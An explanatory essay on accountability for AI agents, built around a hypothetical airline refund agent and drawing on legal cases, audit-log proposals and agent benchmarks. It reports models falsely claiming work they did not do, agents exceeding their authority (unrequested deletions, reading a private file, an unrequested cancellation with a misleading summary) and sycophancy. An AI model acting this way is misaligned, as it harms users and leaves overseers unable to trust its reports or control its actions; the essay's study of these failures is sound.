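One reply is that people can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the particular event. An airline that knows its agent mishandles one request in a hundred cannot predict which customer will suffer, but it chose to let the agent act without review and can answer for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The reply covers most of the mistakes a refund agent is likely to make, but not a harm that nobody could have expected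 after sensible testing.

For those cases, it helps to separate accountability from blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a forum can require an explanation and a payment without finding anyone at fault. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every direct harm from an agent that would otherwise go uncompensated. The rule is meant to ensure that somebody always has an incentive to prevent the harm, and it doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

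A robot that learns can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The parents might receive compensation and a full explanation, yet still find nobody who did anything wrong. Society already tolerates this in some accidents. Matthias notes that if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, no one blames the technician, whose signals take 20 minutes to arrive. But the space agency chose to risk its own vehicle. The child never agreed to the experiment, which is a good reason to make the manufacturer pay even when it is not to blame.

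Assigning responsibility by rule can also be unfair. Shavit and colleagues warn that a party may be held responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented. They add that people who must approve many decisions have little time to consider each one. If an airline gives an employee ten seconds to approve each refund, the employee can be blamed for mistakes but has little power to stop them.

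Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), sets out conditions that would make such an arrangement fairer. In Mateescu's account, delegation redistributes responsibility but does not remove it. The person who delegates should have authorised the particular activity, set limits on it, and be able to work out what the agent did and why. That person should also be able to interrupt or reverse the agent's actions, and keep enough practical skill to judge them. For example, an employee who has not personally handled a refund for two years may no longer notice when the agent gets one wrong.

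These conditions reduce the gap only where people can meet them. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would restore human control but make the system useless in those places.

### Agents that take part in accountability

Cranefield and Oren ask what an AI agent would need to take part in accountability by giving accounts, asking for them and improving as a result. Most work on the subject instead treats an AI system as something for people to monitor and explain.

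In their example, a human operator supervises robots from several countries in a fictional earthquake relief operation. A robot carrying supplies takes a longer route to make way for a robot rescuing casualties. The supply robot then meets an obstacle not on its map and arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded people waiting for it gets much worse.

The operator questions both robots. The rescue robot says it was on a high-priority mission, which the operator accepts. The operator then asks the supply robot why it did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow such a request only when the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots, sends the urgent supplies by air, and tells the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance so they can fly more often.

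A few days later, several of the drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had postponed the maintenance without asking a technician about the possible effects. The operator's remedy for the earlier failure had caused this one. The supervisor makes that consultation mandatory. The operator is therefore both a forum, to which the robots answer, and an actor, who must answer to the supervisor.

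No robot in the story suffers a penalty. Cranefield and Oren draw on research that lists other remedies: correcting the error, compensating the victim and preventing it from happening again. The first and last of these can work on a machine, which is why the example is persuasive. The example also assumes that the robots report truthfully and know which rule they followed. Neither is certain for an agent built on a language model, so an engineer would have to compare its self-reports with its records.

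An agent that may later have to account for its actions should choose methods that leave a record and decide during the task what information to keep. It also needs to keep track of what it has agreed to do. Cranefield and Oren describe a proposal by Baldoni and colleagues under which an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and can state in advance what it needs to achieve them. A refund agent built this way could tell the airline that it is declining a request because it cannot see the customer's insurance record.

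Like a well-prepared witness, such an agent would help a forum establish what happened and prevent it from happening again, but the airline would still be the party that pays.

### Trusting an agent and trusting the people behind it

People say that they trust a map app or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explains that philosophers disagree about whether people can mean this literally. On the most common view, trust is reliance plus a further attitude that makes sense only towards a being capable of goodwill or commitment. The standard example is the people of Königsberg, who relied on the philosopher Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day. If he had stayed at home, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. On this view, a customer can likewise rely on a refund agent but cannot trust it, because software has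 no goodwill.

Other accounts allow trust in things. Viehoff describes Nickel's proposal that a person trusts an AI system by giving it discretion over something valuable and expecting it to serve its purpose. Under this proposal, the system's designer is to blame if it fails. For Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without questioning whether it will work, as a climber might rely on a rope. An airline that has stopped checking the refunds its agent issues would trust the agent in Nguyen's sense, even without good reason.

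Viehoff thinks that either kind of concept would work if everyone knowingly used the same one. But the narrow concept has a drawback that its defenders have missed. If trust applies only to people, so does distrust, which makes it harder to express suspicion of a machine. Nickel's version fits best with the argument about sanctions, because it lets a customer trust or distrust the agent while directing any blame at people.

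In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) treat responsibility for an agent's actions as shared among users, developers and the agents themselves. This makes it natural to place trust in the people and the system together. A competent agent deserves less trust in a careless company than in one that checks the agent's work and compensates people for its mistakes.

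How the partners share responsibility depends partly on who decides how much risk the agent takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer fixes or tightly limits. They imagine two diners who agree that one restaurant is much better than another and that they have an even chance of getting a table at the better one. The first diner would take the chance, and the second would rather book the worse restaurant. If a proxy gambles for the first diner and fails, it has done what that diner would have done, but if a tool gambles for the second and fails, that diner misses a meal because of the developer's choice.

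### Dividing duties among developer, deployer and user

When several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. At least four parties could have prevented the purchase.

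| Party | Role | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | Make the model more reliable and better at following users' goals |
| System deployer | Builds and runs the system around the model, including its tools and interface | Require the user's approval before the agent acts |
| User | Starts the agent and gives it a goal | Keep the power to make purchases |
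| Airline | Sells the ticket | Require a person to confirm the purchase |

Shavit and colleagues suggest that society should agree on a minimum set of good practices for each role. After an accident, investigators could then look for the party that fell short of them. They do not say how a court should divide the damages, and they expect the answer to vary. For example, more responsibility may fall on a doctor who uses an agent for diagnosis in a hospital, but more may fall on the company if it sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

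One organisation can also have several roles. For a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's software, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the role of deployer with the company that makes the app. Roles are harder to assign for the refund agent. The customer starts the conversation and states the goal, which looks like a user's role, but the airline decides what the agent may do and what rules it follows. It would be strange to give the customer a user's share of the responsibility, and a Canadian tribunal has refused to do something similar.

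### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. This was wrong, and the airline refused his application. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

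Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct rule appeared on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

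According to Business Law Today, the airline had admitted before the case that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Although the airline could fix the chatbot, the tribunal could require an explanation and payment only from the airline.

The ruling settles less about AI agents than its fame suggests. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary on the case (Sookman, 2024), cites a later report that the chatbot was not built with AI. If so, the ruling applies the old principle that a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it. An American court had already held an insurance company to a policy that its computer renewed, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. A future defendant could object that nobody told a language model to give a particular answer.

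Sookman also notes that Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The company might have argued that, although the answer was wrong, it had trained and tested the chatbot with reasonable care. Other companies will probably make this argument, and the outcome could depend on how good their tests were. Air Canada also didn't appear to rely on terms and conditions disclaiming liability for mistakes, so the ruling doesn't show whether such terms would have protected it.

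Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would give such terms more weight. He relies on Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. From this he argues that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, but the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service. This argument works reasonably well for a company that buys a model and can test it or switch supplier. It is less convincing for Moffatt, who had no practical way to test the chatbot and, in Rivers's view, no duty to double-check it.

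Burgess also suggests extending responsibility to AI agents when tracing it to people becomes impractical. He imagines the law treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. This risks letting companies escape responsibility in the cases where they kept the worst records.

### What California law now rules out

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 prevents one version of this escape. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) linked the law to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

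The words "developed, modified, or used" cover developers, deployers and users, and the law does not rank them or make any of them automatically liable. It removes only one defence. A defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far someone else was at fault.

If an AI refund agent in California cancelled the wrong person's booking, the airline could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that its software supplier was partly to blame, or that nobody could have predicted the error. If a court accepted that second argument, the customer might lose, and Matthias's responsibility gap would remain in that case. The argument would be much harder to make if the airline's own tests had already shown the same error.

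## How accountability is measured through records, fault-finding and truthful reports

Accountability is a relation between an actor and whoever can question that actor, so no single score measures it. Cranefield and Oren, following earlier work by Schillemans, divide the relation into three phases: the actor supplies information, the other party questions it, and then the other party reaches a judgement. A benchmark can test whether the information would be good enough to support the questioning and judgement, though it cannot reproduce those phases. A tester can check whether the records show what happened, whether anyone can locate the fault, whether the agent's own account is true, and whether the agent stayed within its authority.

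A hypothetical refund case illustrates all four questions. Suppose the airline now uses three agents. A service agent talks to customers, a rules agent checks whether they qualify for a refund, and a bookings agent changes the database. A customer with flu and an uninsured economy ticket asks how much she would get back if she cancelled. The rules agent looks at one of her older, insured bookings and reports that she qualifies. The service agent treats her question as a request to cancel, and the bookings agent cancels the ticket and pays the refund. The customer has lost a seat she hoped to use, and the airline has paid money it did not owe. The service agent closes the case with a short summary stating that the customer requested cancellation, her eligibility was confirmed and the refund was issued.

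### Whether the records show what happened

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier shows people or systems interacting with an agent that it is an agent, and which one. A log records the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. The paper also proposes real-time monitoring, in which software analyses the agent's activity as it happens.

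Only the company that runs the agent can keep a full log. An outside service, such as a payment processor, can log only the calls that reach it. The company may also decide not to store what users typed, to protect their privacy. An agent can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had a method for detecting this.

Designers can make software record its activity automatically, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out is an advantage over human staff. But even a long log may not connect an action to the person who wanted it. In the refund case, the database log shows that the bookings agent cancelled the ticket with valid credentials. The customer's message and the rules agent's lookup are in other logs, and nothing links them to the cancellation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases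 like this, where a call comes from a properly identified agent but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs cannot in general show which delegation an action belonged to. A delegation is a grant of authority from a person to an agent. Suppose a supervisor gives the bookings agent two jobs on the same afternoon, cancelling duplicate bookings and processing refunds for sick passengers. The log lists 40 cancellations, any of which could belong to either job, and comparing their times may not show which. The paper's proof is that if no entry records the delegation, different ways of dividing the entries between delegations all produce the same log.

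Mishra and Sharad's example does not illustrate this, because its two supposedly different ways of dividing six actions group the same three actions together. The general argument doesn't depend on the example, but it is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because an investigator can often make a good guess, for instance if a cancelled booking had an exact duplicate.

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that adds a delegation identifier to every call. A session number would not be enough, because one job can run over several sessions if the agent retries, and any agents it starts have their own sessions. The gateway therefore also records which delegation led to which. In its basic form, it sorts actions into reading, writing, sharing and invoking without inspecting their contents. This protects privacy, but an entry would not show, for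 example, the size of a refund. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs.

*SARC* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a record should contain: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, which tool it used, under whose authority, which rules the system checked, and what the results were. An investigator with such a record would find the customer's question at the start and no check that she had said yes.

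Proving who authorised an action is hardest in long chains of agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action at the third or fourth handover. It is easier for single purchases, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which *Provable Authority* (2026) describes. There, the user's approval is a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. If the airline had required a mandate like this for every cancellation, the bookings agent would have had none to present, because the customer never approved anything.

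Identifiers also go out of date. An entry that names "the refund agent" is ambiguous if the airline has since replaced the model inside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that credentials expire, that agents be unable to transfer them, and that the operator recheck them when the model changes.

A tester could measure traceability by picking completed actions at random and asking an outsider to reconstruct each one from the records alone. The score would be the share of actions that the outsider can trace to a person's instruction. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds a requirement it calls auditability, which means that an independent reviewer must be able to determine whether each access was authorised when it took place.

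### What companies disclose about their agents

Outsiders can seldom run such a test, so they have to rely on what companies publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer agents in more depth, collecting 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety, evaluation and social impact.

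| Finding from public information | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of reasoning, without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Published identifiers that websites can use to recognise the agent | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |
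| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a website can check the signature against a public key and confirm where the request came from. Six other agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so their actions would appear in the website's log as those of a human visitor. Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

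A company may keep records even where an entry is absent. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. For many business products, they could not tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

Those business products raise a further difficulty, because no single company sees the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. If the airline had built its refund agents this way, it might need records from two or three companies to explain one cancellation.

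### Whether anyone can locate the fault

Even with a complete record, someone still has to work out which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do this, using a dataset called Who&When. The dataset contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another set of realistic web tasks. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built system of five agents whose failed runs had up to 130 steps.

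Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the step and a written reason. They looked for the decisive error, a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because the experts had to revisit websites to check whether the information had been available. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

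In the refund case, the decisive error is the rules agent's use of the wrong booking. If the rules agent had reported that the customer had no insurance, the service agent would probably have told her that she would get nothing back, and she would still have her seat. But the service agent also mistook a question for a request. If the airline corrected only the decisive error, the service agent might make the same mistake with the next customer who does qualify for a refund.

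Another weakness of the formal definition is that it assumes every step after the correction also goes right. Taken literally, it always selects the first mistake, even one the agents had already fixed. The experts avoided this by looking for mistakes serious enough to cause the failure directly, which required judgement. Rerunning the system from the corrected step would give firmer evidence, but one successful rerun would prove little because agents vary so much between runs.

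Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same failures. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it found the right step 14.2% of the time. No single method achieved both figures.

The second figure is close to chance. It is an average over short and long runs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. Random guessing finds the right step in 19% of the short runs and 4% of Magentic-One's runs, for an average of about 12%. GPT-4o scored 15% on the short runs without the correct answer, which is worse than guessing. On the longest runs, with more than 90 steps, every method's score fell to nearly zero.

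Combining the two approaches raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Magentic-One's steps slightly, to 12.3%. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name the agent at fault, then went through only that agent's steps. This used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the log. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not reliably better than GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models could do.

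Rough answers can still be useful. When given the whole log, GPT-4o came within five steps of the error in 43% of Magentic-One's failures, which would save a human reviewer some time. Every method also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused these failures, so an engineer would know what to improve first. But the methods were too inaccurate to reliably find the cause of an individual failure, which is what the customer who lost her seat needs.

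The dataset also assumes that an agent is at fault. In the previous section's example, the refund agent followed an outdated policy text that the airline's staff had failed to replace. Any method that has to name an agent would wrongly blame one for the staff's mistake.

### Whether the agent's account is true

A user who never opens the log will usually still read the agent's summary, which a tester can check by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each with the records. In the refund case, "refund issued" is true. "Customer requested cancellation" is false, as the transcript shows. "Eligibility confirmed" accurately repeats what the rules agent reported, but that report was wrong. An honest agent could have made that last claim, so the tester should note both whether a claim is true and whether it matches the information the agent had.

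Models sometimes report work they did not do. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Transluce, 2025) found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 frequently did this. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model claimed to have tested one by running a program, although it had no tool for running programs. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model falsely blamed a copying mistake.

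Training can reward this behaviour by accident. If a grader cannot tell a finished task from a convincing claim that it is finished, both earn the same reward. To try to remove this incentive, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second report after its main answer, stating where it had and hadn't followed its instructions (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). This report, called a confession, was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model, unlike the delivery robot in the previous section, loses no reward by reporting a failure.

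The researchers tested the model in situations unlike its training, including some designed to bring out invented facts and attempts to cheat the grader. It often confessed to faults it had concealed in its main answer, though training made its confessions only modestly more honest. A confession also can't include a mistake the model hasn't recognised, so the service agent that mistook a question for a request might sincerely report no faults.

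Even a true admission may not reveal the cause. If a manager asks the service agent why it cancelled the ticket, the model receives the text of the run and produces an explanation that fits it. "I assumed that she wanted to cancel" is plausible, but anyone who had read the transcript could have written it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation did not match its internal computation. One process estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

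A written admission, such as the one from the agent in the PocketOS incident, is therefore good evidence of what happened only where the records confirm it, and weak evidence of why it happened. An experiment can give better evidence of the cause. The airline could replay the conversation many times, with and without the words "I haven't decided yet" in the customer's message. If the cancellations stop when those words are included, the ambiguity of her question was part of the cause.

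### Whether the agent stayed within its authority

An agent can keep perfect records and describe its actions truthfully, yet do things that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using an idea of authority taken from the law of agency. A user's instruction authorises only what it covers, and anything beyond that exceeds the agent's authority even if it does no harm. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but also archives and deletes some of the emails without being asked. This exceeds its authority even though it deletes only promotions.

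The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. They then varied the setting, stakes and pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

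The test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. There is always a permitted way to finish the task. A language model plays the user. It answers questions and refuses any proposal to do something forbidden, but it never warns the agent unprompted.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of them, or 19.2%.

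| Model | Runs exceeding authority | At low effort | At high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped about 1.5 times as often. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often, while the overall rate stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped less often in OpenAI's own scaffold (13.5% of runs) than in Anthropic's (18.9%), with low and high effort combined.

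Agents could also overstep in runs that failed. In one task, a user asked for the current quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing the task.

#### How to read the 19.2%

The overstepping rate that Zhang, Li and colleagues report is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will overstep in daily use. Their test's design does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one. They built every task around a situation in which an agent had overstepped or might do so, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain text planted by an attacker. Ordinary work presumably has fewer such situations. However, the test counts only the forbidden actions listed in advance, so it misses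 any others.

In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the pressure on the agent, the agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an attacker's text and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary difficulty, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Much of the overstepping would therefore remain even with defences against attackers. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% of matching runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

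Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see, so this does not prove that asking prevents overstepping. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent contacted the user, it did so only after its first forbidden action. The simulated user always replied, but real customers might not, because they are asleep or tired of being asked.

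The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each configuration. In 24.3% of the combinations of task and agent, at least one of the three runs exceeded the agent's authority. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%, so an agent that oversteps on a task apparently tends to do so again when the task is repeated. An airline can therefore find those tasks by testing and block the actions concerned. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that explicitly limit what an agent may do, a control that Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately left out.

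Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 verdicts about authority. In one disagreement, a user had asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought this went beyond the request, while Claude treated the additions as context. Claude was told to trust saved files and server logs over the AI agent's closing message. When judging completion, however, it could accept a closing message that reported the result, so a convincing false report might have counted as a finished task. The human agreed with all 100 completion verdicts that the researchers checked.

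By this definition, the service agent exceeded its authority when it ordered the cancellation, because the customer had asked only for a figure. That would be true even if she had been insured and the refund had been correct. The airline's policy allowed the agent to cancel only after the customer explicitly agreed.

### Whether anyone reads the record and acts on it

An airline could do well on all of these tests without holding anyone to account, if its staff never open the records. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the tests cover the information an actor supplies but not the questioning or the judgement. The surveys of deployed agents likewise show which companies disclose that a log exists, but not how many failures anyone investigated.

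*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now produce more code and other material than people can inspect, and that requiring people to try would tire them out. It proposes showing reviewers a selection instead, such as the key decisions, the assumptions behind them and the points of uncertainty. The paper offers this as a vision and has no data on whether it works. If the agent makes the selection, the reviewer is again relying on the agent's account. The service agent's summary was such a selection, and it left out that the customer had only asked a question. Selecting by fixed rules would be safer, for example with a rule that sends a reviewer every cancellation with no record that the customer agreed.

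Measuring the people's accountability would take different evidence. An airline could place known errors among its agents' records and measure how many its reviewers find and how quickly. It could also track how many confirmed faults led to a change and whether the same faults recurred. In the refund case, the evidence would be that an employee noticed the cancellation before the customer complained, gave her back the seat, and had both the rules agent and the service agent corrected. None of the benchmarks or surveys described above collects these figures.

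## What responsiveness to feedback means and what experiments show

A responsive refund agent accepts a supervisor's correction about the insurance rule and remembers it, but doesn't give in to a customer who is wrong about the policy. To test for this, a tester has to know where each piece of feedback comes from and how long it should apply.

### Where feedback comes from and how long it should last

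| Feedback | Usual source | How long it should last | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | A tool | Until the fault is over | The booking system asks the agent to wait five seconds |
| Correction of the current task | The user | The rest of the run | "I asked for the price, not for a cancellation" |
| Instruction to stop | Someone with authority over the agent | Until that person lifts it | A manager halts all refunds |
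| Standing correction | A supervisor | All later sessions, until the rule changes | "Insurance covers illness" |
| Retraining | The model's developer | Every run of the new model | The developer trains the model on policies it used to misread |

An agent can overestimate or underestimate how long feedback applies. It might treat a five-second wait as permanent and abandon a task it could have finished, or apply a supervisor's standing correction only to the current customer, so the supervisor has to repeat it the next day.

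Retraining changes the model itself, while every other kind of feedback only adds to the text that the model reads. The effects of retraining therefore last longest, but they also reach users who had no complaint. A new version can disrupt behaviour that people relied on, as the 2023 update to GPT-4 did when it broke software that directly ran code the model wrote.

The sources also differ in what information they provide and how reliable it is. An error message is usually accurate, but it may not show what to do next. A customer may know things that the airline's records don't contain, such as which of two trips she meant, but she may also be mistaken or dishonest about the rules.

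### Responsiveness, obedience and sycophancy

Unlike an obedient agent, which does what it is told, a responsive agent has to judge whether the feedback is right and whether the person giving it has the authority to change anything. The supervisor can change how the agent applies the insurance rule and a customer cannot, but if a customer says that the agent has opened her sister's booking, the agent should check. The exception is an instruction to stop, which an agent should follow whether or not the reason is good, because a needless pause usually does little harm and people need a way to halt an agent that has misjudged its own work.

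Sycophancy is giving way to a user's view when the user is wrong. In a single exchange it can look exactly like responsiveness, because in both cases the agent apologises and changes its answer. A tester must know who was right to tell them apart. One likely cause of sycophancy is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards giving way if raters prefer agreement to accuracy.

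### A measure that counts both mistakes

As an illustration, a tester could score an agent like this:

responsiveness = rate of changing after correct feedback − rate of changing after wrong feedback

Medical statisticians use the same subtraction, called Youden's index, to score diagnostic tests, but it is not an established metric for agents. The agents in the table are invented.

| Agent | Changes after correct feedback | Changes after wrong feedback | Difference |
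|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Usually tells right from wrong | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

An agent that always yields to feedback would rank first on a test that used only correct feedback. A score based on the difference between how often an agent yields to correct feedback and how often it yields to incorrect feedback would rate the agent that always yields the same as one that ignores all feedback, because neither agent's behavior depends on whether the feedback is right.

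A tester could have a simulated supervisor object in the same words to 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones, so that the agent cannot pass by reacting to the tone. After a correct objection, the tester should count a change only if the agent switches to the right action, since it can also swap one mistake for another. Agents sometimes change their answers between runs for no reason. This raises the rate of change after both correct and mistaken objections, so much of the effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

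The difference does not show which agent is more useful, because usefulness depends on how often the feedback is right. If 95 of every 100 corrections from supervisors are right, the agent that always yields responds properly to 95 of them, and the more discriminating agent to about 90. If only half of customers' objections are right, the agent that always yields responds properly to 50 of every 100, and the more discriminating agent to 85. A tester should therefore report both rates as well as the difference, separately for each source of feedback.

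### Nearly perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use near-ideal feedback. A solver model attempted a question, a second model with access to nearly complete correct answers explained what was wrong, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the solvers included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and three of Meta's Llama models.

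The Llama models improved more when a stronger model explained their mistakes than when they were told only that an answer was wrong. But every solver's accuracy levelled off below what it would have reached by using all the feedback it received.

To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort by cause the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after the last round. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, o4-mini attributed 65% of the failures to Claude failing to incorporate good feedback and 28% to faults in the feedback itself. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it attributed all of the failures to Claude, but there may have been only a few, since the competition has just 30 problems. Human checkers agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

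#### The causes the researchers tested

Repeating earlier wrong answers can't fully explain why the solvers fell short. The researchers first added randomness by raising the temperature by 0.15 each round, which made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then had the solver produce 25 answers at a time and discarded any it had already tried. This helped more, but accuracy still fell short. On a question with four options, only the right answer is left once three wrong ones have been discarded, so a solver that still fails has not produced the right answer once in 25 attempts.

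Confidence predicted resistance better. The researchers asked a question 50 times, grouped the matching answers and calculated the semantic entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. They compared this with the share of initial mistakes that feedback removed, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would count as one half. For the two Llama models analysed, feedback removed almost none of the mistakes when H was low and between 40% and 80% when H was high.

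This correlation doesn't show that lowering a model's confidence would make it more responsive to feedback. It is still worrying for the refund agent, because the airline most needs to correct a mistake that the agent makes confidently every time.

The experiments did not support other explanations for why solvers resisted feedback. Solvers were no more likely to resist it on questions about famous people and places than on questions about obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps made little difference, and different models mostly resisted feedback on different questions.

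Jiang and colleagues also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and would update their view. The solvers answered yes more than 95% of the time, but then often failed to update. A tester should therefore check an agent's next action rather than rely on its acknowledgment of the feedback.

#### How much feedback helps newer models

These solvers date from 2025 or earlier and answered questions without tools. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of flawed answers made with and without the user's feedback. In realistic conversations, a large model resolved 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

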